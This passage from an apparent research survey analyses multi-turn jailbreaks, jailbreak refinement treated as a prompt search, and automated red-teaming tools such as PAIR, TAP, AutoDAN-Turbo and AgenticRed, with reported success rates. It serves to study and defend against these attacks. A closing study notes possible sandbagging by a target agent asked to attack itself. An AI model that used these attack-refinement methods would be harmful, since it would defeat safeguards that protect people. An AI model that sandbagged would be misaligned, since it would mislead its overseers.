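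On GPT-4o, the ActorBreaker attack's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8% under the tight budget. X-Teaming, which can restart with a new strategy, fell from 87.9% to 71.7%. Crescendo rose slightly, from 74.2% to 79.3%, and never lost more than 3.2 percentage points on any of the four models. Extra attempts therefore explain a good deal of some attacks' success but very little of Crescendo's. The comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because Zhang and colleagues measured only how much each attack depends on its budget. They didn't include an attack that simply repeats a single prompt, so their results don't show how much the other attacks gain over plain repetition.

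Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks. Crescendo became much less successful when they replaced its method of writing messages with another attack's. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that performed best under the strictest conditions, write each message after reading the conversation so far, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. The researchers suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming may make better use of the target's replies. This is plausible, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

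If self-conditioning plays a part in jailbreaks, models that reason before they answer should resist them better. Under the tight budget, and when three judges had to agree on each success, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o but only 18.3% with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model that can reason. But OpenAI also protects GPT-5 with classifiers and monitoring, so the difference may have nothing to do with reasoning.

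### Deliberate order or sheer length

Multi-turn attacks may also work because a long context weakens refusals, whatever it contains. In *SoK*, a systematisation of research on multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) compared this explanation with the idea that attacks work because they introduce the harmful goal in a deliberate order. They reviewed 45 attack methods and found that methods with more careful ordering also tend to produce longer conversations. Earlier results therefore couldn't separate the two effects, and the team went on to run its own experiments.

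One of these used an attack called Foot-in-the-Door, which begins with safe, related questions and gradually makes them more sensitive. The researchers compared it with asking for the harmful content once and with persistence, which means rephrasing a refused request up to ten times. The table shows the share of requests for which each approach succeeded.

| Approach | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
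|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Persistence | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Compared with asking once, Persistence added 2 to 6 percentage points, while Foot-in-the-Door added 39 to 62. This doesn't settle the objection about extra attempts, because the retries seem to have taken place within one conversation, where the earlier refusals stayed in the context. If past refusals make further refusals more likely, the retries were at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues showed, with 100 tries per request on an older and smaller model, that retries in fresh conversations can do much better.

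The scoring is also open to doubt. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used a single judge and counted a request as successful if any reply scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. When Zhang and colleagues rechecked Foot-in-the-Door's results on GPT-4o and required three judges to agree, the attack's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. The 71% in the table could also be much too high, though it might not fall as far, because the two studies used different judges.

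A further experiment kept the number of messages fixed and varied how malicious they were. Seven small open models each received a series of preparatory questions before a harmful request. The questions became steadily more malicious, stayed at a low level, or varied at random. With Llama 3, the rising series succeeded on 82% of the 50 requests, the low-level series on 46% and the random series on 48%. With Vicuna 13B, an older model, the rising and low-level series succeeded every time, and the random series on only 28% of requests.

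The paper describes the rising order as the strongest on every model, but on three of the seven it only tied with one of the alternatives. Order clearly mattered for Llama 3. For some weaker models, a series of answers to mildly malicious questions was enough. The record of compliance could explain this, but so could a general tendency to give in easily. The random order's poor results on Vicuna are harder to explain. Perhaps an early blunt question drew a refusal, which made later refusals more likely.

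The researchers say only that their results are consistent with deliberate ordering having an effect beyond the amount of text. They also tested the components of ActorAttack, which approaches the same goal by several routes. Adding routes, which amounts to making extra attempts, helped less as their number grew. Removing the gradual build-up within each route weakened the attack more than using fewer routes did. Extra attempts and careful ordering therefore both seem to help.

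### How to test whether the exact words matter

A tester who reuses a model's phrase in the next message and gets an answer can't tell whether the phrase, the subject or the extra attempt made the difference. None of these studies separates those causes either. In the Crescendo experiment, the two final messages differed in how explicit they were. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed tags or whole replies, and Li, Wulianghai and colleagues changed the order of questions.

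*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer with a defence that rewords a model's replies while keeping their meaning. This made multi-turn attacks less successful. However, the new wording is meant to mislead the judge that guides the attacker, so the result doesn't show that the original words affected the target model.

A controlled test could use the same kind of rewording. The researcher would save a conversation up to the target's latest reply and prepare a second version of that reply with the same meaning. Call the original wording A and the new wording B. The reply in the context can use either wording, and so can the next request, which gives four combinations. Each possible cause predicts a different pattern:

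| What matters | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Repeating words from the context | Requests succeed more often when their wording matches the reply's |
| The model's own phrasing | Requests in wording A succeed more often, whichever reply is in the context |
| Only the topic and meaning | All four combinations succeed equally often |

Wording B would have to be as explicit as wording A and about as long, since the Crescendo measurement shows how much difference explicitness can make. People who don't know which version is which could check that the two match. Another model's answer to the same message would be a good source for wording B, because it would read as naturally as the original.

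The researcher would draw the same number of replies for each combination, each from a fresh copy of the saved conversation. Sending the plain request equally often in new conversations would show how often retries alone succeed, and sending it after an equally long conversation on another subject would show the effect of conversation length. Telling a success rate of 20% from one of 30% takes roughly 300 replies per combination. The researcher would also need many different requests, because a phrase may happen to suit one of them.

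With an open model, the researcher could also measure the probability the target assigns to each wording. None of the studies above did this, so it remains a conjecture that a model assigns higher probability to its own phrases in a user's message and that this makes refusal less likely. The test wouldn't require dangerous requests. Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions, and researchers could use similar models to run the test and publish all of its material.

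## Refinement as a search over prompts

Refining a jailbreak resembles a computer search, in which a program tries a candidate, scores it and uses the score to choose the next one. The comparison helps explain why a partial bypass is useful to an attacker and why mistakes in judging replies are a serious problem. It fits less well when scores depend on luck, when people think of something new, or when a prompt has to work for many requests.

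### The loop in symbols

Gong and colleagues describe the refinement loop with a few symbols. Q is the harmful goal, and Qʲ is the jth version of the attacker's query. The target V answers the query, the judge J compares the answer with the goal, and the updater U writes the next version:

Aʲ = V(Qʲ)

(sʲ, rʲ) = J(Aʲ, Q)

Qʲ⁺¹ = U(Qʲ, Aʲ, sʲ, rʲ)

A is the answer, s is the judge's score for how harmful it is, and r is other feedback, such as the reason for the score. J and U are usually language models in an automated attack, while in a manual attack a person does both jobs. The judge sees the original goal Q, so an answer to a query that has become too mild should score low.

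In a multi-turn attack, this loop runs within each message. The attacker stops rewriting a message when it scores higher than every earlier message, or when the allowed number of rewrites runs out. The whole attack counts as a success once the judge gives the maximum score.

| Part of a search | In jailbreak refinement |
|---|---|
| Search space | All possible prompts, or all sequences of prompts in a multi-turn attack |
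| Objective | The chance that the target fully answers the harmful request |
| Feedback | The answer, the score and the reason |
| Update rule | The updater U, which writes the next query |
| Stopping rule | The maximum score, or the end of the query budget |

The score is only an estimate of the objective. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt optimisation for harmless tasks, defines R(p, x) as the reward that prompt p earns on task x, and looks for the prompt with the highest average reward over all tasks. If the tasks were harmful requests, the average over many requests and repeated attempts would measure a bypass's reliability. The refinement loop works on one request and usually gets one reply per query, so a high score is weak evidence of reliability.

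Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe human and automated attacks as the same four-step loop: propose, score, select and update. They also ran a contest in which a successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so contestants kept refining prompts that already worked to make them shorter.

### Flat and rugged landscapes

Researchers who study search problems often use the idea of a fitness landscape. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), a paper on software settings, defines it as a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates are neighbours, and a score for each candidate. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) explains that a rugged landscape has many local optima, the local maxima described earlier. A search that takes only small upward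 steps can get stuck at any of them.

It is hard to define which prompts are neighbours because that depends on how the updater edits them. If each edit changes one word, a prompt's neighbours are those that differ from it by one word. But a language model can rewrite a whole prompt in one step, so it may be able to improve a prompt that a single-word updater cannot.

Many prompts in a jailbreak search get the same score, because a refusal gets the lowest score however close the prompt came to working. A partial bypass scores higher, which gives the search its first sign of which direction to take. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker model against Data Sentinel, a defence against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model is processing for someone else). The first attempts all scored low. Midway through training, the attacker model found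 a few prompts that partly worked, and then it improved quickly. Against other defences, the scores rose more gradually.

Other parts of the landscape may be rugged. *GAMBIT* (2026), which describes an attack on models that read both images and text, argues that a small change, such as in prompt length, can turn a refusal into an answer even if the role, context and tone stay the same. It concludes that no well-defined best prompt exists and that attackers can only trade success against the number of queries.

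Zhu, Smyth and colleagues measured ruggedness on harmless tasks. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checked how far apart two prompts could be before the accuracy of one no longer helped predict the accuracy of the other. This distance was short for two of the three tasks and about four times as long for the third, classifying terms in financial documents. The results of small edits are a better guide to the next step on a smooth landscape like that one.

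### Four ways to search

The simplest method is blind retrying, in which an attacker repeats a prompt or writes new ones without using the earlier results. It needs only a judge that can recognise success. If each independent try works with probability p, at least one of n tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The first success takes 1/p tries on average, so blind retrying is impractical when p is tiny. According to Nasr and colleagues, any method becomes random search if its score shows only success or failure, because the attacker can't tell which failures came close.

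Retrying can still compete with more elaborate methods. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to vary repeated runs of a multi-turn attack. One reused a single strategy and relied on randomness to produce different conversations, while the other took a new strategy from a prepared list for each run. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the list of strategies caught up later. Each run still used feedback from the target, but the restarts did not use feedback from earlier runs. *SEMA* (2026) describes an attacker model that plans a whole conversation without reading the target's replies. This attacker also succeeds more often with more attempts.

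An attacker can also use hill climbing, which means keeping the best prompt so far and replacing it only when a rewrite scores higher. This requires a score that can reflect partial progress. Gong and colleagues tested how much one multi-turn attack depends on hill climbing by letting it move on from some messages that hadn't improved the score. The attack succeeded less often as they allowed more of these messages.

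Hill climbing stalls at local optima or when the updater's suggestions become repetitive. *GuardVal* (2025) reports such repetition in loops that simply feed replies back to an attacker model. An attack can respond by occasionally accepting a worse candidate, a tactic that *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes for attacks that use a model's numerical scores to choose their next query. It can also restart from a different prompt, which loses little work if the first attempt stalled early.

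In branching with pruning, the attacker writes several versions of each promising prompt, tests them all and drops the weakest, so the search doesn't depend on a single prompt. This takes more queries per round (twelve for three versions of each of four prompts), and the judge must be able to rank replies even when all of them are poor. The search stalls if the surviving prompts are variations on one idea, or if it drops a good prompt because of one unlucky reply. To keep its attempts varied, *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) runs several searches in parallel, starting them with different strategies. Its judge also rates each reply on several dimensions, which gives the attacker model more information than a single score.

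A population search keeps a larger pool of prompts, changes some of them and combines others. In *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025), an attacker model writes new prompts after seeing high-scoring and low-scoring examples from the pool. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues give a language model two prompts and a summary of the errors each one caused, then ask it for a new prompt that combines the strengths of both.

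Such a search needs many queries and a varied pool, and it stalls when the pool fills with near copies. Nasr and colleagues sorted their prompts by length and diversity and kept the best one of each kind, so that one successful type couldn't crowd out the rest. Their search could use up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Results varied widely between runs, which suggests that several shorter runs might have worked better than one long one. They also tried a simpler population search and came to doubt that the exact algorithm matters much.

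*GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, reports higher success rates with more computing power for both retrying and refinement. The retrying attacks were best-of-N, which make many attempts and keep the best. The refinement was done by an agent that tests its attack against the target and revises it.

The search method may matter less than the quality of the prompts it chooses from. Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between attacks and found that the method of writing new prompts mattered more than the methods for repairing failed ones or for deciding when to retry or restart.

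### How reusing the model's wording narrows the search

The updater U receives the target's answer Aʲ, so it can borrow words from it. An attacker who does this searches only text that the target is known to produce, rather than every phrase they could think of. A larger share of these candidates will work if the target is less likely to refuse its own phrases, but this is still a conjecture, as explained in the previous section.

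Suppose an attacker can think of 1,000 phrasings, of which 10 work, and the target's earlier replies contain 50 phrasings, of which 5 work. If the attacker picks at random and allows repeats, finding a working phrasing takes 100 queries on average from the first set and 10 from the second, even though the second contains half as many working phrasings.

If none of the 50 candidate prompts works, the attacker gains nothing by searching them longer. This is a real risk because a target's replies reflect what it already writes without refusing. A hedged answer contains plenty of cautious wording but may lack the words for the missing part, in which case the attacker has to bring in language from elsewhere.

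Researchers narrow searches in other ways too. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025), which deals with harmless tasks, uses a language model to mark the words that probably caused the errors and edits only those. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) samples replies from the target and steers the search towards one of them, since the target is already fairly likely to write it. This narrows the choice of replies to aim for, not the choice of prompts as reusing the model's wording does. *SEMA*'s attacker model never reads the target's replies and so can't borrow from them, which shows that an attack can succeed without this kind of narrowing.

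### A worked example

Suppose a prompt needs three improvements before it works. The attacker looks for them one at a time, and each query has a 0.3 probability of finding the next one. If the judge detects every improvement and the attacker keeps it, each improvement takes 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 queries on average, and all three take 3/0.3 = 10.

If the judge detects only complete success, all three improvements must appear in the same prompt. This has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the attacker needs 1/0.027, or about 37, queries on average. If the judge detects partial progress but misses half of the real improvements, the attacker discards the missed ones. The chance of finding and keeping an improvement then falls to 0.15, and the attacker needs 3/0.15 = 20 queries on average.

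| Case | Expected queries | Chance of success within 10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognises every improvement | 10 | 62% |
| The judge misses half of the improvements | 20 | 18% |
| All three improvements must appear at once | 37 | 24% |

With a budget of ten queries, blind retrying succeeds more often than refinement with the poor judge, although it takes more queries on average. This is because blind retrying can succeed on the first query, while an attacker who adds one improvement at a time needs at least three.

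A judge can also rate a worse rewrite higher. If each query has a 15% chance of losing an improvement the attacker already has, the expected number of queries rises from 10 to about 14. If the judge also misses half of the real improvements, it rises to 40, slightly more than blind retrying takes. Refinement therefore helps only if the judge is reasonably accurate.

All these figures assume that query results are independent and that the probabilities never change. In practice, one improvement may work only after another is in place, or may undo it. Improvements will also come faster over time if the updater learns from its failures, and more slowly if it runs out of new changes to try.

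### Where the comparison breaks down

A jailbreak's score often depends on a single random reply, so it is less reliable than the scores in a textbook search usually are. Choosing the highest of many such scores favours prompts that did well by chance, a problem known as the winner's curse. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues encountered it when they improved a mental-health chatbot's prompt over eight rounds of tests on real users. After each round, they adopted the new prompt with the largest measured gain in users returning the next day, or kept the old one if none did better. The measured gains totalled 29.4%, but only 13.2% after correcting for the winner's curse.

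A jailbreak prompt tested only a few times can score well by luck. Suppose an attacker tries 20 prompts five times each, and each prompt has a 20% chance of working on any try. There is about a 70% chance that at least one prompt succeeds three or more times, and so appears to work at least 60% of the time. If the attacker keeps only prompts that beat this score, a better prompt may fail to replace the lucky one.

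The search can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. Against the StruQ defence, Nasr and colleagues' attacker model learned that repeating a string many times raised its score, although this revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases. *Diagnose Before You Refine* uses separate evaluators for its final results, so a prompt that scores well only with the judge used during refinement doesn't automatically count as a success.

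The target may also change during the search. Gong and colleagues' V(Qʲ) leaves out the earlier conversation, whereas Zhang and colleagues make each reply depend on both the query and the history, so a retry in the same conversation does not repeat the same test. Purpura and colleagues distinguish attacks that keep reworking one prompt from those that build on the conversation. The target stays fixed only when the attack reworks one prompt, and only until the provider updates the model or its filters.

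Some defenders train their models on successful attacks while the attacker is also learning. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) considers several explanations for why attacks then become less varied. If one of them is right, variety will fall less, or not at all, when the defender stays fixed.

People can also change the task itself, as in the Claude Fable 5 case, where the request switched from reviewing code to fixing it. A search that scores only small changes to the original request would be unlikely to find such a switch.

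Nasr and colleagues compared their population search with human contestants on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while every scenario was solved by at least one contestant. But up to several hundred people worked independently on each scenario, and the search had only one run. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search used many disguises, encodings and languages, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. The contestants' advantage may therefore be due as much to their number as to their originality.

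Finally, a prompt that scores well on the requests it was tested on may do worse on others. Chang and colleagues' results suggested this risk for a prompt refined on a single request, but it can also arise when a search uses many examples. In the financial classification task, the most elaborate of Zhu, Smyth and colleagues' three methods had the highest accuracy on the examples used for optimisation, but a simpler method did best on new ones.

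### Prompt optimisation for ordinary tasks

Developers use similar loops to make prompts work better on harmless tasks. Some of these methods ask a language model how to change a prompt and treat its advice as a "textual gradient", by analogy with the gradient descent that one of Inie and colleagues' participants mentioned. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this analogy on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. If the feedback worked like a gradient, wrong feedback should have made the prompts worse.

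They replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones and found no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three tasks. They think the optimiser mostly added general advice, such as reasoning step by step, which helps whether or not the example answers are right. Feedback still had some value, since rephrasing the prompt without it brought no significant improvement, and methods with feedback usually did better than those without. Some comparisons used only five runs per method and could have missed moderate effects.

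Jailbreak refinement seems to depend more on accurate feedback than prompt refinement for ordinary tasks does, since Gong and colleagues' defence works by misleading the attacker's judge. Some attacks stopped too early because the judge scored a harmless reply as a success, but misleading scores also hindered attacks that had to continue. A likely reason is that an attacker needs to know what the particular target will refuse, whereas general advice helps with most ordinary tasks.

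Zhu, Smyth and colleagues found no single best method for ordinary tasks. They compared a random search that used a summary of past errors, a population search, and a team of AI agents that wrote code to diagnose the errors. Each method did best on one task, beating each of the others by at most about two percentage points. Ruggedness didn't predict which method would do best, since different methods led on the two rugged tasks. They think the kind of error mattered more, and that careful diagnosis helped most when one reasoning mistake led to others.

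These searches also had a much easier starting point. Without any optimisation, the model already got 64% to 71% of the answers right, so the scores could show small gains and losses from the beginning, whereas a new jailbreak may get only refusals. The researchers could also test each prompt on dozens or hundreds of tasks with known answers, which removes much of the luck from the scores. An attacker could similarly try every rewrite on 300 harmful requests, but would then have to send all 300 to the provider for each rewrite.

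## Automated red-teaming tools that run the same loop

In automated red-teaming tools, software runs the refinement loop, and a language model called the attacker model usually writes the prompts. Purpura and colleagues describe the loop as the common framework behind most of these tools, which differ mainly in what they keep from one round to the next. Some tools now have reported success rates close to 100% on several well-known models, but much of their effectiveness still comes from techniques that people invented.

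Most of the tools date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced the models these tools were built to attack. Results from before 2025 therefore show how the methods compare with each other, but provide little evidence of how well current models resist them.

### PAIR and TAP

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is the simplest version of the loop. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, designed it to need only replies from the target. The user supplies a harmful request. The attacker model reads all its earlier prompts, the target's replies and the judge's scores, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and then writes the next prompt. The target sees each prompt in a new conversation, so it has no record of earlier attempts. PAIR stops when the judge accepts a prompt and returns that prompt.

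Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on seven models with 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. PAIR could make up to 90 queries per request, in 30 independent streams of three rounds each. It succeeded on 88% of the requests with Vicuna 13B, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 7B and none with Claude 2. An earlier method called GCG, which uses a model's internal computations to search for effective strings of tokens, succeeded on 56% of the requests with Vicuna and needed about 256,000 queries for each.

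Successes were most likely in the first or second round of a stream. In very long streams, the attacker model began to repeat itself and results got worse. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from its 30 fresh starts than from refinement within each stream. When Chao and colleagues removed the written assessment, the success rate with Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. But the complete tool scored 88% in another test with the same attacker and target, so the drop could be due to chance.

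The judge also affected the results. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it rarely mistakes a harmless reply for a jailbreak. In a test against human labels, it wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. PAIR's true success rates may therefore have been higher than the published ones.

TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, adds branching and pruning to PAIR. In the version tested in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacker model writes four variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards any that stray from the original request before they reach the target, which saves queries. The evaluator then scores the target's replies to the rest, and the ten best prompts go through to the next round, each with its own history of prompts, replies and scores. TAP returns the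 first prompt that gets a perfect score, or stops after ten rounds.

On 50 requests from another benchmark, AdvBench, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 90% of the time and used an average of 28.8 queries per request, while PAIR succeeded 60% of the time and used 39.6. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded 60% of the time and PAIR 24%, but TAP used 116.2 queries per request, about twice as many as PAIR. Neither tool succeeded often against Llama 2 7B.

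Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each addition in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version of TAP | Success rate | Average queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without removing off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The version without branching had 40 separate attempts at each request, so its lower score isn't due to fewer queries. Removing off-topic prompts saved queries and raised the success rate. Mehrotra and colleagues think that off-topic prompts could otherwise fill all ten places, leaving no room for useful ones.

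### Automated Crescendo

Crescendomation automates the Crescendo attack by building a conversation, whereas PAIR and TAP look for a single prompt. Russinovich and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the attack and examples of successful conversations. GPT-4 summarizes each reply from the target and uses the summary to write the next message. The target receives that message with its own earlier replies still in the context.

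In the *MT-JailBench* comparison described earlier, automated Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 18.3% with GPT-5 under a ten-message limit.

The output is a whole conversation, which is harder to reuse than a single prompt. If the target answers the first message differently next time, the second message may no longer fit.

### Fuzzing and evolutionary methods

In fuzzing, software testers feed a program many altered inputs and watch for failures. GPTFuzzer, from 2023, applies this idea to jailbreaks by having a language model rewrite existing human-written templates. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that this method needs working jailbreaks to start from, whereas TAP needs only the harmful request.

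Evolutionary methods are the population searches described earlier. The tool in *Be a Multitude to Itself* started with just 12 prompts from earlier attacks on popular models. It showed the attacker model a weak example alongside each strong one, to keep the model from copying the strong ones.

The researchers made 30 prompts for each combination of eight topics and eight models, then rewrote some in other forms, for a total of 4,800. The original prompts succeeded 67% of the time on average, against 47% for the best competing method. The rewritten versions were slightly more varied in meaning but succeeded less often, at 56% to 64%.

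These percentages are shares of the prompts written, whereas those for PAIR and TAP are shares of the requests fulfilled, so they aren't directly comparable. The prompts also only had to provoke unsafe output on a broad topic, which is easier than getting a particular answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the attacker, the judge and one of the targets, although people checked the replies with middling scores.

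### Libraries of strategies and principles

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every request and don't reuse what they learned about the target from earlier ones. AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a library of strategies it can reuse. When one prompt scores higher than another, a language model describes what changed, and the tool stores that description as a strategy. It indexes each strategy by a numerical representation of the meaning of the target's reply to the weaker prompt. When the target later gives a similar reply, even to a different request, the tool retrieves the strategies that helped most after such replies and passes them to the attacker model. If none helped much, it tells the attacker model to try something else.

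Liu and colleagues built an initial library with 50 requests, then extended it in five passes through HarmBench's 400 requests, with up to 150 rounds per request in each pass. They froze the library and tested it on the same 400 requests. The best version succeeded on an average of 57.7% of them across eight models, compared with 33.1% for the strongest competitor. Its success rate was 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and 34.3% on Llama 2 7B. Learning and testing on the same requests could have inflated these figures, but success fell by less than 4% on requests from other collections.

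Building the library can take up to 300,000 queries over five passes before the test begins, although the tool stops early whenever it succeeds. Many of the answers also seem to have been poor. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.25 out of 1, so the successes averaged only about 0.43 even if every failure scored zero.

Liu and colleagues also ran TAP on the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Mehrotra and colleagues had used. TAP succeeded on 35.8% of the requests, compared with 84% in the earlier study. The two studies used different requests and judges, so success rates from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking tools.

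The Composition of Principles tool, or CoP, replaces the learned library with a short list of principles written by people. *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) used seven, each describing a general way to alter a prompt, such as rephrasing or expanding it. The attacker model picks one or more, applies them to the best prompt so far and keeps the result if it scores higher. The tool also scores how closely each new prompt matches the original request and discards those that have drifted too far. It returns the best prompt, and the tester can see from the record of principles how that prompt was made.

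With a limit of 20 rounds, CoP succeeded on 88.75% of HarmBench's 400 requests with GPT-4 Turbo and 78% with Gemini Pro 1.5. On a sample of 50 requests, it succeeded on 60% with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Successful attacks on GPT-4 Turbo took only 1.5 queries on average, so most needed little or no refinement. Refinement mattered much more with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where successful attacks took 16.1 queries on average.

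These averages exclude failed requests. If every failed request against Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 20 queries, the total was about 49 queries per success, three times the published figure.

### Systems that design the red-teaming procedure

People designed the procedure in all the tools above, including how many prompts to write at a time and what information to keep. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) leaves these choices to a language model. GPT-5 reads an archive of red-teaming programs with their success rates and writes several new ones. The system tries each new program on a few requests, tests the best one more thoroughly and adds it to the archive for the next generation. It also passes on records of which prompts worked and which failed. The result is a program that can attack any request, rather than a prompt for a single request.

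Yuan and colleagues developed programs against three small open models, using requests from HarmBench. Success rates reached 96% with Llama 2 7B, 98% with Llama 3 8B and 100% with Qwen3 8B. After the rate stopped rising, later generations of programs needed fewer queries per success. Yuan and colleagues then tried the programs on commercial models without further adjustment. The table compares these results with figures for other tools, which they took from a separate study.

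| Tool | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 100% | 88% | 60% | 48% |
| X-Teaming | 95.5% | 75.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% |
| PAIR | 72.5% | 38.5% | 3% | 13% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.5% | 21.5% | 12% | 1% |

The paper's text gives 44% for Haiku 4.5 instead of 48%, which would put AgenticRed slightly behind X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack that can restart with a new strategy. AgenticRed also trailed X-Teaming on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its clearest lead was on GPT-5.2. PAIR did much better than AutoDAN-Turbo on both GPT models, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite on older ones.

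Some of AgenticRed's successes were probably weak or false. Its average StrongREJECT scores on the three open models were 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85, well below what the success rates suggest. People who reviewed 200 of the replies agreed with the judge on 88.5% of them, but the judge had marked as successful a quarter of the replies they considered unsuccessful.

AgenticRed also depended heavily on what it started with. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two programs in the original archive, the system stopped improving after the second generation. Its results were also worse when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5.

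### What happens to the target's words

The tools make very different use of what the target writes.

| Tool | Use of the target's replies |
|---|---|
| Automated Crescendo | Carried forward, since the replies stay in the conversation and shape the next message |
| PAIR and TAP | Read as feedback by the attacker model, which is free to borrow from them |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Read as feedback, to find strategies that worked after similar replies |
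| *Be a Multitude to Itself* and CoP | Ignored apart from the judge's score |
| AgenticRed | Depends on the program |

AgenticRed's most successful program listed the phrases in the target's replies that marked failed attempts as refusals, and used the list only to keep the target from repeating them.

Like *SEMA*, CoP can succeed without borrowing any of the target's wording. None of these studies compares two versions of the same tool that differ only in whether they borrow wording. PAIR would suit such a comparison because its attacker model already receives the target's replies. Some optimisers also work better when they aim for text phrased as the target would phrase it.

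### The target as critic and as proposer

Any refinement loop involves two jobs, working out why the last attempt failed and writing a better one. Most tools treat them as a single step. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (October 2026), Kang, Rawls and colleagues separated them into criticism and proposal, and asked whether the target itself should do either.

They compared three ways to divide the work of explaining why an attack failed and writing the next attempt. In the first, separate sessions did both jobs. In the second, the target explained the failure in the session where it occurred, and a separate attacker used the explanation to write the next attempt. In the third, the target did both. The same underlying model filled every role within each comparison, so the differences come from each session's context and task, not from one model being more capable.

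The targets were AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The tasks came from DTAP-Bench, a benchmark that simulates telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding software. In direct misuse, the attacker gives the agent a harmful instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in something the agent reads during a harmless task. The judge inspects the simulated software afterwards and counts an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action, which is a stricter test than having a model rate text.

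The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, with GPT-5.1 running in two different agent frameworks.

| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | All attacks | Direct misuse | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

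Criticism from the target raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points. Kang and colleagues think this is because the target's session still holds the instructions, the results from each tool and any visible reasoning. An outsider who sees only that an agent did nothing harmful can't tell whether it recognised the attack, ran into a software error or never opened the file with the hidden instruction. Each of these calls for a different change. The gain was larger for indirect injection, where an attack can fail at more points.

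To test this explanation, they removed the reasoning from the target's context before asking it for criticism. With Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate fell from 42% to 25% for direct misuse and from 31% to 17% for indirect injection. With GPT-5.1, it fell from 71% to 65% and from 82% to 67%, respectively. The reasoning clearly helped, but a separate critic might do just as well if it received the complete record, including the reasoning. The advantage may therefore come from the information rather than the target's insight into itself.

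People who refine prompts by hand sometimes ask a model for this kind of help too, as described earlier.

Letting the target write the next attack as well cost 17.0 points. Open refusal accounts for part of the loss. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, but the pattern varied with the model and the framework:

- GPT-5.1 in the OpenClaw framework almost never refused when a separate session wrote the attacks. When it had to write them itself, it refused in 84.0% of tasks, and success at direct misuse fell from 86.2% to 56.7%.
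- GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's own framework refused in only 3.6% of tasks when it wrote the attacks, yet success at direct misuse still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 71% to 80% of tasks under every arrangement, and writing its own attacks made relatively little difference.

The result in OpenAI's framework needs another explanation. Kang and colleagues say it is consistent with sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability without refusing, but they don't claim to know whether the model did so deliberately. The result may also have a more ordinary cause, since the separate attacker keeps a history of earlier attempts and has instructions written for that job, and either could help it write better attacks.

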